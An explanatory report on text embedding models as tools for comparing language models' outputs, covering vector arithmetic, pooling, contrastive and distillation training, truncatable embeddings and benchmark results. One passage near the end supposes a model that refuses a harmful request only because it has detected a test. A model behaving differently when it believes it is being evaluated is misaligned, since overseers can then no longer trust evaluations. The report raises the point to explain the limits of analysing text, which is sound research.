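# Text embedding models as interpretable vector spaces for analysing generated text

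## What it means to place generated text in a vector space

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. A trained neural network, the embedding model, computes the list. It gives every text a list of the same length, so a computer can compare any two texts by arithmetic. *LDIR* (2025) reports that the list usually contains between 768 and 4,096 numbers. Search engines use embeddings to match queries with documents, and embeddings also help to sort texts by topic or find passages that a chatbot can draw on. Researchers have also begun to study language models by embedding the text they write. In this report, the generating model is the language model that wrote the text under study.

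Suppose an analyst collects one answer to each of 10,000 prompts from both an old and a new version of a language model. She wants to know what the new answers have in common and how they differ from the old ones. At a minute per answer, reading them all would take more than 300 hours. Counting words would be quick, but it would treat two answers that make the same point in different words as unrelated. An embedding model instead maps each answer to a point in a vector space. Answers with something in common should lie near one another, and the difference between versions is represented by the shift from each old answer to the new answer to the same prompt. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a base model with an altered version of it, and also uses the same prompts for both so that differences between prompts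 are not mistaken for differences between models.

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) carried out a larger version of this task in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*. They gave the same 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, and used the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B to convert each answer into 4,096 numbers.

### Vectors, lengths and angles

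A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers it has. Take two vectors of dimension three:

a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (4, 0, 3)

Each vector marks a point in three-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The arrow's length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, by Pythagoras' theorem. So a has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and b has length √(16 + 0 + 9) = 5.

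The dot product multiplies the entries in matching positions and adds the results:

a · b = (1 × 4) + (2 × 0) + (2 × 3) = 10

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, here 10 / (3 × 5) ≈ 0.67. It equals the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The same formulas apply to vectors with 4,096 entries, although the sums are longer and the arrows can't be drawn.

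Cosine similarity ignores vector length. Doubling a to (2, 4, 4) doubles both its length and its dot product with b, so the cosine remains 0.67. The straight-line distance between the two points does change, from about 3.74 to about 4.58, so an analyst has to say which measure she uses. Qiao and colleagues did not rescale their embeddings to a common length, and they averaged the straight-line distances between two models' answers to the same prompts. The closest pair of models, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4.1-mini, were about 6.8 apart, while gpt-2, a model from 2019, was about 88.5 from the others on average. These distances have no unit and would change with a different embedding model or set of prompts, so only their relative sizes are informative.

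A single score also doesn't show how two texts are alike. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that a high similarity may reflect shared meaning, a looser relatedness, relevance to a query or mere overlap in wording. If the analyst's new answers are close together, she still has to find out which kind of similarity they share.

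### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Most current embedding models and language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network looks up a starting vector for each token, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector using information from other tokens in the text. Models that generate text usually revise a token's vector using only the tokens before it. The word "light" starts with the same vector in "the suitcase is light" and "switch on the light", but after a few layers the two vectors differ because the earlier words are different.

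A hidden state is a transformer's vector for one token at one layer. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers, and the median answer in Qiao and colleagues' data was 74 tokens long. Passing an answer of that length through the model produces 74 × 36 = 2,664 hidden states.

A generating model uses the final hidden state of the latest token to predict the next one, appends a token to the text and repeats. An embedding model instead reduces its final token vectors to a single vector for the whole text, a step called pooling. A 74-token answer and a 700-token answer both become vectors of the same length, and much of the detail about individual tokens is lost.

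### Coordinates and feature directions

Each number in an embedding is a coordinate that gives the text's position along one axis, just as the first number in (4, 0, 3) gives a position along the first axis. In an ordinary embedding, there is little reason to expect each coordinate to measure a specific property, such as politeness.

A feature direction is any direction in the space, not necessarily an axis, along which a nameable property of texts varies. Suppose that in the three-dimensional example formality increases along u = (2/3, −2/3, 1/3), which has length 1. The dot product of a text's vector with u is the text's position along that direction. It is 2/3 − 4/3 + 2/3 = 0 for a and 8/3 + 0 + 1 ≈ 3.67 for b. The text represented by b is therefore more formal, and measuring formality uses all three coordinates.

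Rotating all the embeddings together changes their coordinates but preserves every length, dot product and cosine. Training that rewards only the right similarities therefore does not favour embeddings in which a property lines up with a single coordinate.

A measurement on language models shows how widely a direction can spread. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, derived directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as warmth and coldness, from the hidden states of three families of open models. To count how many coordinates take part in a direction v, they used the participation ratio:

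PR(v) = (Σ vᵢ²)² / Σ vᵢ⁴

The ratio is 1 for a direction along a single axis and equals the dimension of the space when all coordinates contribute equally. For the formality direction u above, it is 81/33, or about 2.5 out of a possible 3. At the middle layers of each model family, the median across the 1,036 concepts was in the hundreds, so inspecting one coordinate at a time would have revealed only a small part of each concept. The result concerns hidden states, and an embedding model could behave differently, but it shows that a space can have a usable direction for a concept without a coordinate dedicated to it.

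Cosine similarity can compare directions as well as texts. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.943 between the warmth–coldness and empathy–indifference directions. The median similarity between warmth–coldness and the other 1,035 concepts was 0.163.

The idea that properties correspond to directions predates current language models. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to the finding that, in vectors for single words, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", which suggests a direction for gender. The pattern is less general than this example implies. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Some properties do not form a straight line. Researchers have found that transformers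 arrange the days of the week in a circle, which fits a repeating cycle, and no single direction could order them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in that model, the definition of the property and the dataset. Without those details, a claim such as "this space has a direction for honesty" is too vague to test.

An embedding space can also be built so that each coordinate has a meaning. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a space in which each coordinate is the answer to a yes/no question. With the questions "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?", a sentence about a study on the benefits of exercise becomes [1, 0, 1]. The system predicts these answers from an ordinary embedding, using a small trained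 model for each question. The ordinary embedding therefore already contains much of the information, though readers can't interpret it from the coordinates themselves.

### Three spaces that are easy to confuse

Studies of generated text use vectors from three sources. All are lists of numbers, so the same formulas apply to each, and researchers can easily apply a conclusion about one kind to another without noticing.

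| Space | What one vector describes | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model's space | A whole text | The text and any embedding model |
| Hidden states of the generating model | One token at one layer of the model that wrote the text | Access to the generating model's weights |
| Hidden states of a reader model | One token at one layer of a model run over the finished text | The text and access to the reader model's weights |

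A network's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Some developers publish them, while others keep them private but let customers send prompts and receive text.

Of the three, only the generating model's hidden states take part in producing the text. An experimenter can check this by changing them. Scherbakov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a short post on whether people can change their economic circumstances, and it wrote that hard work and opportunity make change possible. When they added the direction for helplessness to its hidden states as it wrote, the model produced a post about people stuck where they were born. This experiment can't be done with an embedding, because an embedding is computed only after the text is finished and changing it doesn't affect the model that wrote the text.

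A reader model is a language model that an analyst runs over text from another source to describe that text using the model's own hidden states. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B as a reader model for answers from other companies' models. They took hidden states from its 50th layer and translated them into labelled concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for that purpose. They found that xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. This finding is about Grok-4's answers, but the vectors behind it describe what Llama computes when it processes such answers, which may bear little relation to what Grok-4 computed while writing them.

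Whether a model is a reader model or a generating model depends on its role. Qwen3-8B was a reader model when Scherbakov and colleagues passed stories by two other language models through it, and the generating model when they recorded its hidden states as it worked through mathematics problems. An analyst can reproduce a generating model's hidden states only if she has its weights. She then runs the model again over the original prompt followed by its answer, and the hidden states match those from the original run because the same weights and tokens lead to the same computation.

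Different models' vector spaces do not share a coordinate system. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) links a model's vectors to the task it was trained on. A generating model's vectors are used to predict the next token, whereas many encoders are trained contrastively, which pulls the vectors of matching items together and pushes the others apart. Even models trained on the same task end up with spaces that have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes. Subtracting a vector in one model from a vector in another is therefore meaningless, but we can compare how the spaces are arranged by checking whether two items that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

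### Why work from the text, and what decides its worth

The main reason to analyse generated text with a separate embedding model, rather than with the hidden states that produced it, is access. Many of the most capable models have private weights, and Qiao and colleagues note that only a method that needs nothing but text could have covered the closed models in their study. Saved text also remains usable after a model is withdrawn. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) studied how similar models' answers are, and providers withdrew two of its fifteen models between the original data collection and a later check. Nobody could prompt those two models again, but their saved answers were as usable as before.

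The other reason to use embeddings is cost. The obvious alternative is to have a language model read the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes one such method, in which a language model compares two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts and lists the differences, which are then embedded and grouped. The language model has to read the answers again for every new comparison, whereas an embedding can be computed once and reused. Jiang and colleagues found that methods relying on a language model alone cost two to eight times as much as their reader model, which is itself more expensive to run than an ordinary embedding model. The saving may be only a convenience for the analyst with 20,000 answers, but it can determine whether a study of dozens of models is feasible.

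Embeddings are easy to compute, but that is of little use if their coordinates cannot be interpreted. The usual way to interpret a coordinate is to look for what its highest-scoring texts share. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 test of this method by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who used sentence vectors from BERT, an early transformer. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-scoring sentences for coordinates, 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Texts with nearby vectors tend to be similar, so the top-scoring texts in almost any direction will have something in common. A plausible label for a coordinate is therefore no evidence that the coordinate is more meaningful than a random direction.

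A text's position in the embedding space also clearly carries some information about the model that wrote it. In Qiao and colleagues' data, 21 of the 32 models had their nearest neighbour in their own family, compared with about five expected by chance. Three other embedding models ranked the distances between models in much the same order, so the pattern does not depend on one encoder. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) maps what models write when given no topic, and finds DeepSeek's output concentrated on religion and Llama's on the liberal arts. A second embedding model gave a similar map.

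All of this is evidence about how models behave, and it does not necessarily show what happens inside them. Qiao and colleagues observe that outputs can grow more alike while hidden representations remain distinct. An embedding depends only on the text, so two identically worded refusals of a harmful request get the same embedding, even if one model refuses because its training gave it a stable aversion to harm and the other because it has detected a test. That difference may be the one that matters most to developers trying to align a model. To find it, they would need either other prompts on which the two models' answers diverge or the hidden states themselves.

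## How an embedding model turns text into a vector

Different embedding models give the same text different embeddings. A text's embedding depends on how the model combines the text's token vectors into one, and on which texts the model's developers trained it to place close together. The training matters more to an analyst because it determines what the distances between texts measure.

### From a sentence to token vectors

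A tokeniser splits the sentence "The suitcase is light" into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenisers would split "suitcase" in two, but this example treats each word as one token. The model uses the four numbers to look up the starting vectors that enter its first layer.

Each layer works in two steps. In the attention step, it computes a weight for every pair of tokens, then adds a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens to each token's vector. In the feed-forward step, it transforms each token's vector separately. The network also encodes each token's position, so word order affects the result.

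A transformer's attention can be bidirectional, where every token draws on the whole text, or causal, where a token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Most models that generate text use causal attention. Researchers usually call a transformer with causal attention a decoder and one with bidirectional attention an encoder.

If the sentence continues as "The suitcase is light blue", an encoder changes the vector for "light", which can now represent a colour instead of a weight. A decoder gives "light" exactly the same vector in both sentences, because later words such as "blue" cannot affect it.

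### Pooling

Suppose the last layer gives these vectors, with three numbers each instead of the usual hundreds or thousands:

- The: (1, 0, 1)
- suitcase: (4, 1, 2)
- is: (1, 1, 1)
- light: (2, 2, 4)

First-token pooling keeps only the first vector, (1, 0, 1), and last-token pooling keeps only the last, (2, 2, 4). Mean pooling averages all four vectors, which gives (2, 1, 2).

*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) describes how researchers had long represented a sentence by the average of its word vectors, a practice older than transformers. Each word had one fixed vector, so "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" had the same average. A transformer's token vectors depend on word order and context, so the two sentences have different averages.

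Mean pooling still loses information. The average does not show what each token contributed, and vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel. Frequent words with little content also get the same weight as the words that carry the message. In a 74-token answer, the vector for "not" has a weight of 1/74, though the word's effect may be larger because attention also changes the vectors of the words around it. One remedy when averaging word vectors was to give frequent words less weight.

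First-token pooling became common with BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. BERT places a special token at the start of every text, and one of its training tasks used that token's vector to predict whether one sentence followed another. As Stankevičius and Lukoševičius recount, later researchers found that this vector made a poor sentence embedding, no better than older methods. Sentence-BERT, from 2019, used mean pooling instead and trained the network further on pairs of sentences. A small classifier received the two averaged vectors and the difference between them, and training adjusted the whole network so that the classifier could tell how the sentences were related.

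First-token pooling fails in a decoder because the first token's vector depends only on that token, so every text that begins with "The" would get the same embedding. Mean pooling works better but is still flawed, because the averages for "The suitcase is light" and "The suitcase is light blue" would share four identical token vectors, including the one for "light", even though the word has a different meaning in each sentence.

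Only the last token of a decoder can draw on the whole text, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders*. Developers therefore append the same special end-of-text token to every text and use its final hidden state as the embedding. The drawback is that the embedding lacks any detail that attention does not carry to this token, even if another token's vector contains it.

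The alternative is to change the attention. According to *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), LLM2Vec converts decoders by making their attention bidirectional and training them further to predict hidden words and match related texts. In *EmbeddingGemma*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) started with Gemma 3, one of Google's open language models. They first turned it into an encoder-decoder, which has a bidirectional half that processes the input and a causal half that generates the output. After further training, they kept only the bidirectional half.

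The same team found that starting from the encoder-decoder instead of the original decoder raised the average score on a multilingual benchmark by 0.7 points, while starting from random weights lowered it by about 15. They also compared first-token, last-token and mean pooling with a learned weighted average. Mean pooling did best, but the best method scored only one point higher than the worst when averaged over types of task. The network's earlier training therefore matters far more than the pooling method, at least for an encoder. Decoders can also compete without bidirectional attention. Lin and colleagues' decoder scored slightly higher than several bidirectional models built from the same language model, although the training methods also differed.

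### Projection and scaling

Some embedding models multiply the pooled vector by a learned matrix. This linear projection makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of all the old ones, and it can change the number of coordinates. EmbeddingGemma applies two projections, which expand its pooled vector from 768 coordinates to 3,072 and then reduce it to 768 again. Both matrices start with random values, so the axes of the final embedding do not correspond to those of the hidden states.

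Most systems then scale the vector to length 1 by dividing each coordinate by the vector's length. The mean-pooled vector (2, 1, 2) has length 3, so it becomes (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). For two vectors a and b of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine similarity, and the straight-line distance follows from it:

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

Distance and cosine rank neighbours in the same order when embeddings are scaled to the same length, but can disagree otherwise. Qiao and colleagues left their embeddings unscaled, so the distances they measured between models also include differences in length. Those differences are hard to interpret because the training described below uses cosines and gives length no particular meaning.

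### Contrastive training

Developers use contrastive training on pairs of related texts so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Predicting the next token does not require this similarity.

The usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is InfoNCE. It comes from a 2018 method called contrastive predictive coding. For one text, the query, it is

L = −log [ exp(s(q, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, c)/τ) ]

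The symbols have these meanings:

- q is the embedding of the query.
- p is the embedding of its true partner, the positive.
- c stands for each candidate in turn, and the sum Σ runs over all of them, including p.
- s is cosine similarity.
- τ (tau) is the temperature, a small positive number that the developers usually choose in advance.
- exp is the exponential function and log is the natural logarithm.

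The fraction is between 0 and 1, and the fractions for all the candidates add up to 1, so it can be read as the probability that the model assigns to the true partner when picking one candidate. The loss is close to 0 when this probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training averages the loss over many queries and changes the weights slightly to reduce the average.

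Suppose the query is "The suitcase is light" and the temperature is 0.1. There are three candidates:

| Candidate | Cosine | Cosine / 0.1 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bag weighs very little" (true partner) | 0.8 | 8 | 2,981.0 | 0.950 |
| "The suitcase is heavy" | 0.5 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.047 |
| "The treaty failed in parliament" | 0.2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.002 |

The exponentials add up to about 3,136.8, so the true partner has a probability of 2,981.0 / 3,136.8 ≈ 0.95. The loss is −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

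The temperature controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. With τ = 1, the same three cosines would give the true partner a probability of 0.44, and the loss would be 0.83. With τ = 0.05, the value Lin and colleagues used, the probability is 0.998 and the loss is 0.002.

The loss also determines how hard training pushes each wrong candidate away. If a wrong candidate's cosine rises slightly, the loss rises at a rate equal to that candidate's probability divided by τ. This rate is 0.047 / 0.1 = 0.47 for the heavy suitcase and 0.024 for the treaty, so the heavy suitcase has about 20 times as much influence on the next adjustment.

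Adding the same amount to every cosine in the example leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the cosines. Cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for instance, give the same result. A cosine of 0.8 can therefore mean different things in different embedding models.

### Where the wrong candidates come from

The source of wrong candidates, or negatives, that takes the least computation is the batch, the group of pairs that the network processes in one training step. Each query's partner serves as a negative for all the other queries, so a batch of 128 pairs gives every query 127 in-batch negatives without any extra texts to embed.

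Most in-batch negatives are so far from the query that they soon have almost no effect on training. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which look relevant but are wrong. In *BitNet Text Embeddings*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used seven hard negatives for each query in batches of 128, and compared each query with the other queries' hard negatives as well. Each query therefore had 1,024 candidates (128 + 128 × 7), of which one was correct.

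EmbeddingGemma's training gives hard negatives extra weight by multiplying each one's exponential term in the loss by exp(5s), where s is the current cosine similarity between the query and that negative. The factor is about 12 for a cosine of 0.5 and about 2.7 for a cosine of 0.2. Schechter Vera and colleagues also drew each batch from a single dataset, because texts from the same task are harder to tell apart.

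Some supposed negatives are correct matches. For example, if two film reviews in a batch both have the target "positive", each review's target is also right for the other. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves such duplicates out of the sum. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also drops any negative whose similarity score is more than 0.1 above that of the true pair, on the assumption that it is probably an unlabelled match. This protects the model from bad labels, but it can also discard some of the real negatives that the model gets most wrong.

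### The pairs decide what "similar" means

The loss brings together the vectors of texts that the developers paired and separates the rest. It contains no definition of meaning, so the pairs determine which differences between texts the embedding preserves.

A network trained on pairs of sentences about the same topic should place "The suitcase is light" and "The suitcase is heavy" close together, while one trained on paraphrases, with contradictions as hard negatives, should place them far apart. Training on pairs of translations teaches the network to ignore which language a text is in, and training on pairs of texts with the same sentiment label teaches it to place positive reviews of hotels near positive reviews of headphones.

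The pairs can be made without human judgement. The first version of SimCSE, which Gao and colleagues published in 2021, pairs each sentence with itself. The network processes the sentence twice, randomly switching off some of its internal values each time, and so produces two slightly different vectors. The loss pulls these two vectors together and pushes them away from those of the other sentences in the batch. A second version uses labelled pairs. The positive is a sentence that follows from the query, and the hard negative is one that contradicts it.

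Current models learn from a mixture of text pairs. EmbeddingGemma's first round of contrastive training included questions paired with answers, similar sentences, descriptions paired with computer code, and billions of web-page titles paired with the text below them. Zhang and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to write much of their data. Given a passage and a description of a person who might be interested in it, the model wrote a query from that person's point of view, with a specified type, difficulty, length and language. This produced about 150 million pairs. The team later reused about 12 million of these, selecting the highest-quality pairs by keeping those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This filter removes mismatched pairs, but it also favours pairs that an existing embedding model places close together.

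Suppose two models answer a medical question with the same facts, one confidently and the other with many warnings. Both answers match the question, so training on questions and answers does not teach the network to separate them. Their embeddings may still differ, since tone affects the hidden states, but the difference could be small even if tone is what an analyst wants to study.

### Instruction prefixes

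A single fixed arrangement of vectors cannot suit every task. Two complaints about different products should be far apart when customer messages are sorted by topic, but close together when they are sorted by mood. *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) introduced INSTRUCTOR, an embedding model that takes a written description of the task along with the text, so the same text can have a different embedding for each task. Its training data combined 330 datasets, each with a human-written instruction.

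An embedding model can take an instruction without any change to its architecture. The instruction is placed before the text as ordinary tokens, and attention lets the text's tokens draw on them. The model learns during contrastive training to embed text differently depending on the instruction, because the training pairs used with an instruction about topics differ from those used with an instruction about mood.

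Models apply instructions in different ways. Qwen3-Embedding adds an instruction to the query but not the document. EmbeddingGemma adds a short string to both. For example, it can mark the query as a search and the passage as a text with or without a title. Shanbhogue and colleagues randomly left out the task description during training so that their model would also work without one.

Search engines work better when they embed queries and documents with different instructions, because a question rarely resembles its answer. But if an analyst comparing two models' answers embedded one set as queries and the other as documents, part of the distance between the sets would come from the instructions. She should use the same instruction for every text and report it along with the name of the embedding model, because a different instruction produces a different vector space.

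### Distillation from a larger model

Developers often train a small embedding model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. This is called distillation, and there are two main ways to do it.

In embedding matching, the student and the teacher embed the same text, and the loss grows with the difference between their vectors. Schechter Vera and colleagues used this method to train EmbeddingGemma on the embeddings of Gemini Embedding, a larger Google model. They matched the queries, the correct passages and the hard negatives, and found that including the hard negatives improved the results substantially.

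The other method compares similarity scores. In the suitcase example, the training label identifies only the correct candidate, which amounts to probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. A teacher might give 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, which also contains the information that the heavy suitcase is closer to the query than the treaty is. Li and colleagues trained their student to reproduce such probabilities by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

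D(T‖S) = Σ P_T(c) log [ P_T(c) / P_S(c) ]

Here P_T(c) and P_S(c) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to candidate c. The divergence is 0 when these probabilities are equal for every candidate. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) points out that this method passes on the teacher's similarity scores without requiring the student to share the teacher's internal structure. The student's vectors can also have fewer coordinates than the teacher's, because the loss doesn't compare individual coordinates.

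Akram, Sturua and colleagues (2026) report in *jina-embeddings-v5-text* that combining distillation with contrastive training was a more effective way to train small models than either method alone.

A student still differs from its teacher in more than size. *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders* (2026) describes a student with 109 million parameters, or weights, and a teacher with about 600 million. The student scored slightly higher than the teacher on the retrieval task used for the distillation, 79.18 against 78.48, but it lost some of the teacher's general ability. An analyst who wants to explore text on any subject therefore has reason to be wary of a model distilled for a narrow purpose.

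Repeating an analysis with a second embedding model is a good test only if the two models could have disagreed. If one was distilled from the other, their agreement is weaker evidence, because the student may miss the same distinctions as its teacher.

### Vectors that can be cut short

An embedding with 4,096 coordinates takes about 16 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so a million answers need about 16 gigabytes. Keeping only the first 256 coordinates would reduce this to about one gigabyte. In an ordinary embedding, the discarded coordinates could matter as much as the ones kept.

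Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, prepares the vector for shortening. In each training step, the developers compute the loss for the whole vector and again for shorter versions that contain only its first coordinates. EmbeddingGemma's total contrastive loss is the sum of four losses:

L_total = L(first 128) + L(first 256) + L(first 512) + L(all 768)

All four losses use the first 128 coordinates, which must work as an embedding by themselves. Only the loss for the full vector uses the last 256, which can add finer distinctions.

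The user shortens an embedding by dropping the later coordinates and scaling the rest back to length 1. Cutting (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) to two coordinates leaves (0.67, 0.33), which has length 0.75 and scales to (0.89, 0.45).

Shortening a model's vectors reduces quality more for some tasks than for others. When Schechter Vera and colleagues cut EmbeddingGemma's vectors from 768 coordinates to 128, its score for finding relevant documents fell from 62.5 to 55.3, while its score for grouping texts fell only from 51.2 to 50.6. Short vectors may therefore be good enough for sorting a large set of answers into broad themes, but less suitable for finding the closest match to a particular answer.

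Matryoshka training also gives the order of the coordinates some meaning. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the ordinary contrastive loss, but a rotation that mixed early coordinates with late ones would change the cosines of the shortened vectors, and therefore the Matryoshka loss. Rotations within a block, such as the first 128 coordinates, still leave all four losses unchanged. The training therefore orders the blocks, with the most widely useful information first, but gives no reason to expect an individual coordinate, such as coordinate 17, to have a meaning of its own.

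### How current models combine these parts

Four recent families of embedding models use most of these methods: Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding, Google's EmbeddingGemma and Gemini Embedding 2, and the fifth generation of models from the search company Jina AI. Jina AI released the two models in that generation in February 2026 and documents them in *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) and *jina-embeddings-v5-text-nano* (2026).

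| Model | Built from | Parameters | Pooling | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | Last token | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Qwen3 | 4 billion | Last token | 2,560 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3 | 8 billion | Last token | 4,096 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 677 million | Last token | 1,024 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-nano | EuroBERT-210M | 239 million | Last token | 768 |
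| EmbeddingGemma | Gemma 3 | 308 million | Mean | 768 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | Gemini | – | Mean | 3,072 |

All of them support shorter vectors. Jina AI's models go down to 32 coordinates. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Google's announcement of that model, Choi and Duerig (2026) recommend 3,072, 1,536 or 768 coordinates for the best quality.

Qwen3-Embedding keeps the causal attention of its language model and takes the embedding from the end-of-text token. Zhang and colleagues trained it first on the 150 million synthetic pairs, then on about 7 million labelled pairs and the 12 million selected synthetic ones. They then merged several saved versions of the model by interpolating between their weights. For the smallest model, leaving out either the synthetic first stage or the merging lowered the benchmark scores.

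Both Jina models were trained first by distillation from Qwen3-Embedding-4B and then contrastively for retrieval, text matching, clustering and classification. Each task has its own small set of additional weights, so the user chooses a task as well as a text. Jina AI's *jina embeddings v5 text nano* describes the smaller model as using last-token pooling on top of a bidirectional encoder, which shows that pooling and attention are separate choices. The larger model is a poor independent check on Qwen3-Embedding because the two share a base model family and a teacher.

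EmbeddingGemma has 24 layers with bidirectional attention, followed by mean pooling and the two projections. Its training used about 2.1 trillion tokens, of which only 334 billion were for the embedding stages and the rest were for converting the language model into an encoder. Besides the contrastive and distillation losses, training uses a third loss that penalises large dot products between the embeddings of different texts in a batch, which spreads them more evenly through the space. The final model is an average of several versions, each trained on a different mixture of tasks.

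Gemini Embedding 2 has a similar design, with bidirectional attention, mean pooling and one projection, but it also places images, audio and video in the same space as text. Its first training stage uses large batches of noisy pairs to convert the network from generating text to embedding it. A second stage uses better data, often with hard negatives. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports slightly lower text scores for Qwen's models that also handle images than for text-only models of similar size, so accepting more kinds of input does not necessarily help with text.

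Every model in the table was first trained on large amounts of text, most of them as language models. Embedding answers from Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-Embedding-8B may still not recover anything close to the hidden states that produced them, even though the two networks have a common origin. Contrastive training has changed the embedding model's weights, and the model may receive the finished answer without its prompt.

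## Choosing a model and a length of text, and checking what similarity measures

The analyst comparing two versions of a language model has hundreds of embedding models to choose from, and most developers report a score on the same benchmark. She also has to decide whether to embed whole answers or pieces of them. Both choices affect which differences she can detect, so she should test them on a few hundred edited texts before embedding all 20,000 answers.

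### What the MTEB benchmark tests

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a collection of tasks with a public leaderboard. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 162 tasks of ten types, covering more than 250 natural languages and at least 14 programming languages.

El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, compared 26 embedding models on reduced versions of 37 MTEB tasks, which belong to five of the main types. Their scores run from 0 to 100 and are not comparable with those on the leaderboard, but they show how the leading model changes with the task:

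| Task type | What the score measures | Best embedding model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | How often a text's nearest labelled neighbours give it the right label | SFR-2 | 90.8 |
| Clustering | How well computed groups match the known categories | SFR-2 | 66.7 |
| Semantic similarity | How well cosine similarity ranks pairs of texts in the same order as human ratings | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 88.8 |
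| Pair classification | How well a cosine threshold separates matching pairs, such as duplicates, from the rest | KaLM-12B | 87.1 |
| Retrieval | How often the document nearest to a query is the right one | Octen-8B | 56.0 |

Octen-8B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B had the highest averages, 77.2 and 77.0. SFR-2 scored highest on classification and clustering but had the lowest semantic similarity score of the ten best models. Small models averaged nearly as high. Jina AI's v5-text-nano averaged 73.9, the same as SFR-2, which has about 30 times as many parameters. Running any of the embedding models on all 37 tasks cost at most $0.22 in computing time, so the analyst can afford to try several.

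A single average can also hide what changed between two versions of a model. EmbeddingGemma 2 scored about ten points higher than its predecessor on computer code (78.7 against 68.8) but about one point lower on English text (68.5 against 69.7). Its multilingual score rose from 61.15 to 61.36 when every task was weighted equally, but fell from 54.31 to 53.82 when every task type was weighted equally. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) argues more generally that the order of models depends on how the averages are computed.

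Training on the benchmark's own data can also inflate a model's score, so Schechter Vera and colleagues excluded from their comparison any model trained on more than a quarter of the evaluation data.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Like training on questions and answers, a retrieval task doesn't reward a model for separating a rude answer from a polite one with the same facts. The model could even score lower if tone moved the rude answer away from the question. Three of the 37 tasks in El Assadi and colleagues' comparison do depend on attitude, since they are about sentiment or toxicity, but they have little weight in the average.

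Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested 14 embedding models on seven datasets about meaning that a text conveys without stating it. "Bart managed to pass the test", for example, implies that his success was a surprise. Their baseline was a bag of tokens, which records the tokens in a text and ignores their order. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Bag of tokens | Sentence-BERT | Best model |
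|---|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning | 56.5 | 61.7 | 80.3 |
| Stance | 73.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 |
| Implicit hate speech | 59.6 | 60.8 | 67.1 |
| Political bias | 41.6 | 47.9 | 71.5 |
| Average of all seven | 62.2 | 64.8 | 75.2 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that even the best embeddings improve only marginally on the baseline. That fits Sentence-BERT and similar encoders, but it fits models built from large language models less well, since the best of them gained 13 points over the baseline. Gains were large for political bias and small for implicit hate speech. OpenAI's embedding models rank lower on MTEB than many others but did comparatively well here, so the leaderboard is a poor guide for an analyst interested in stance.

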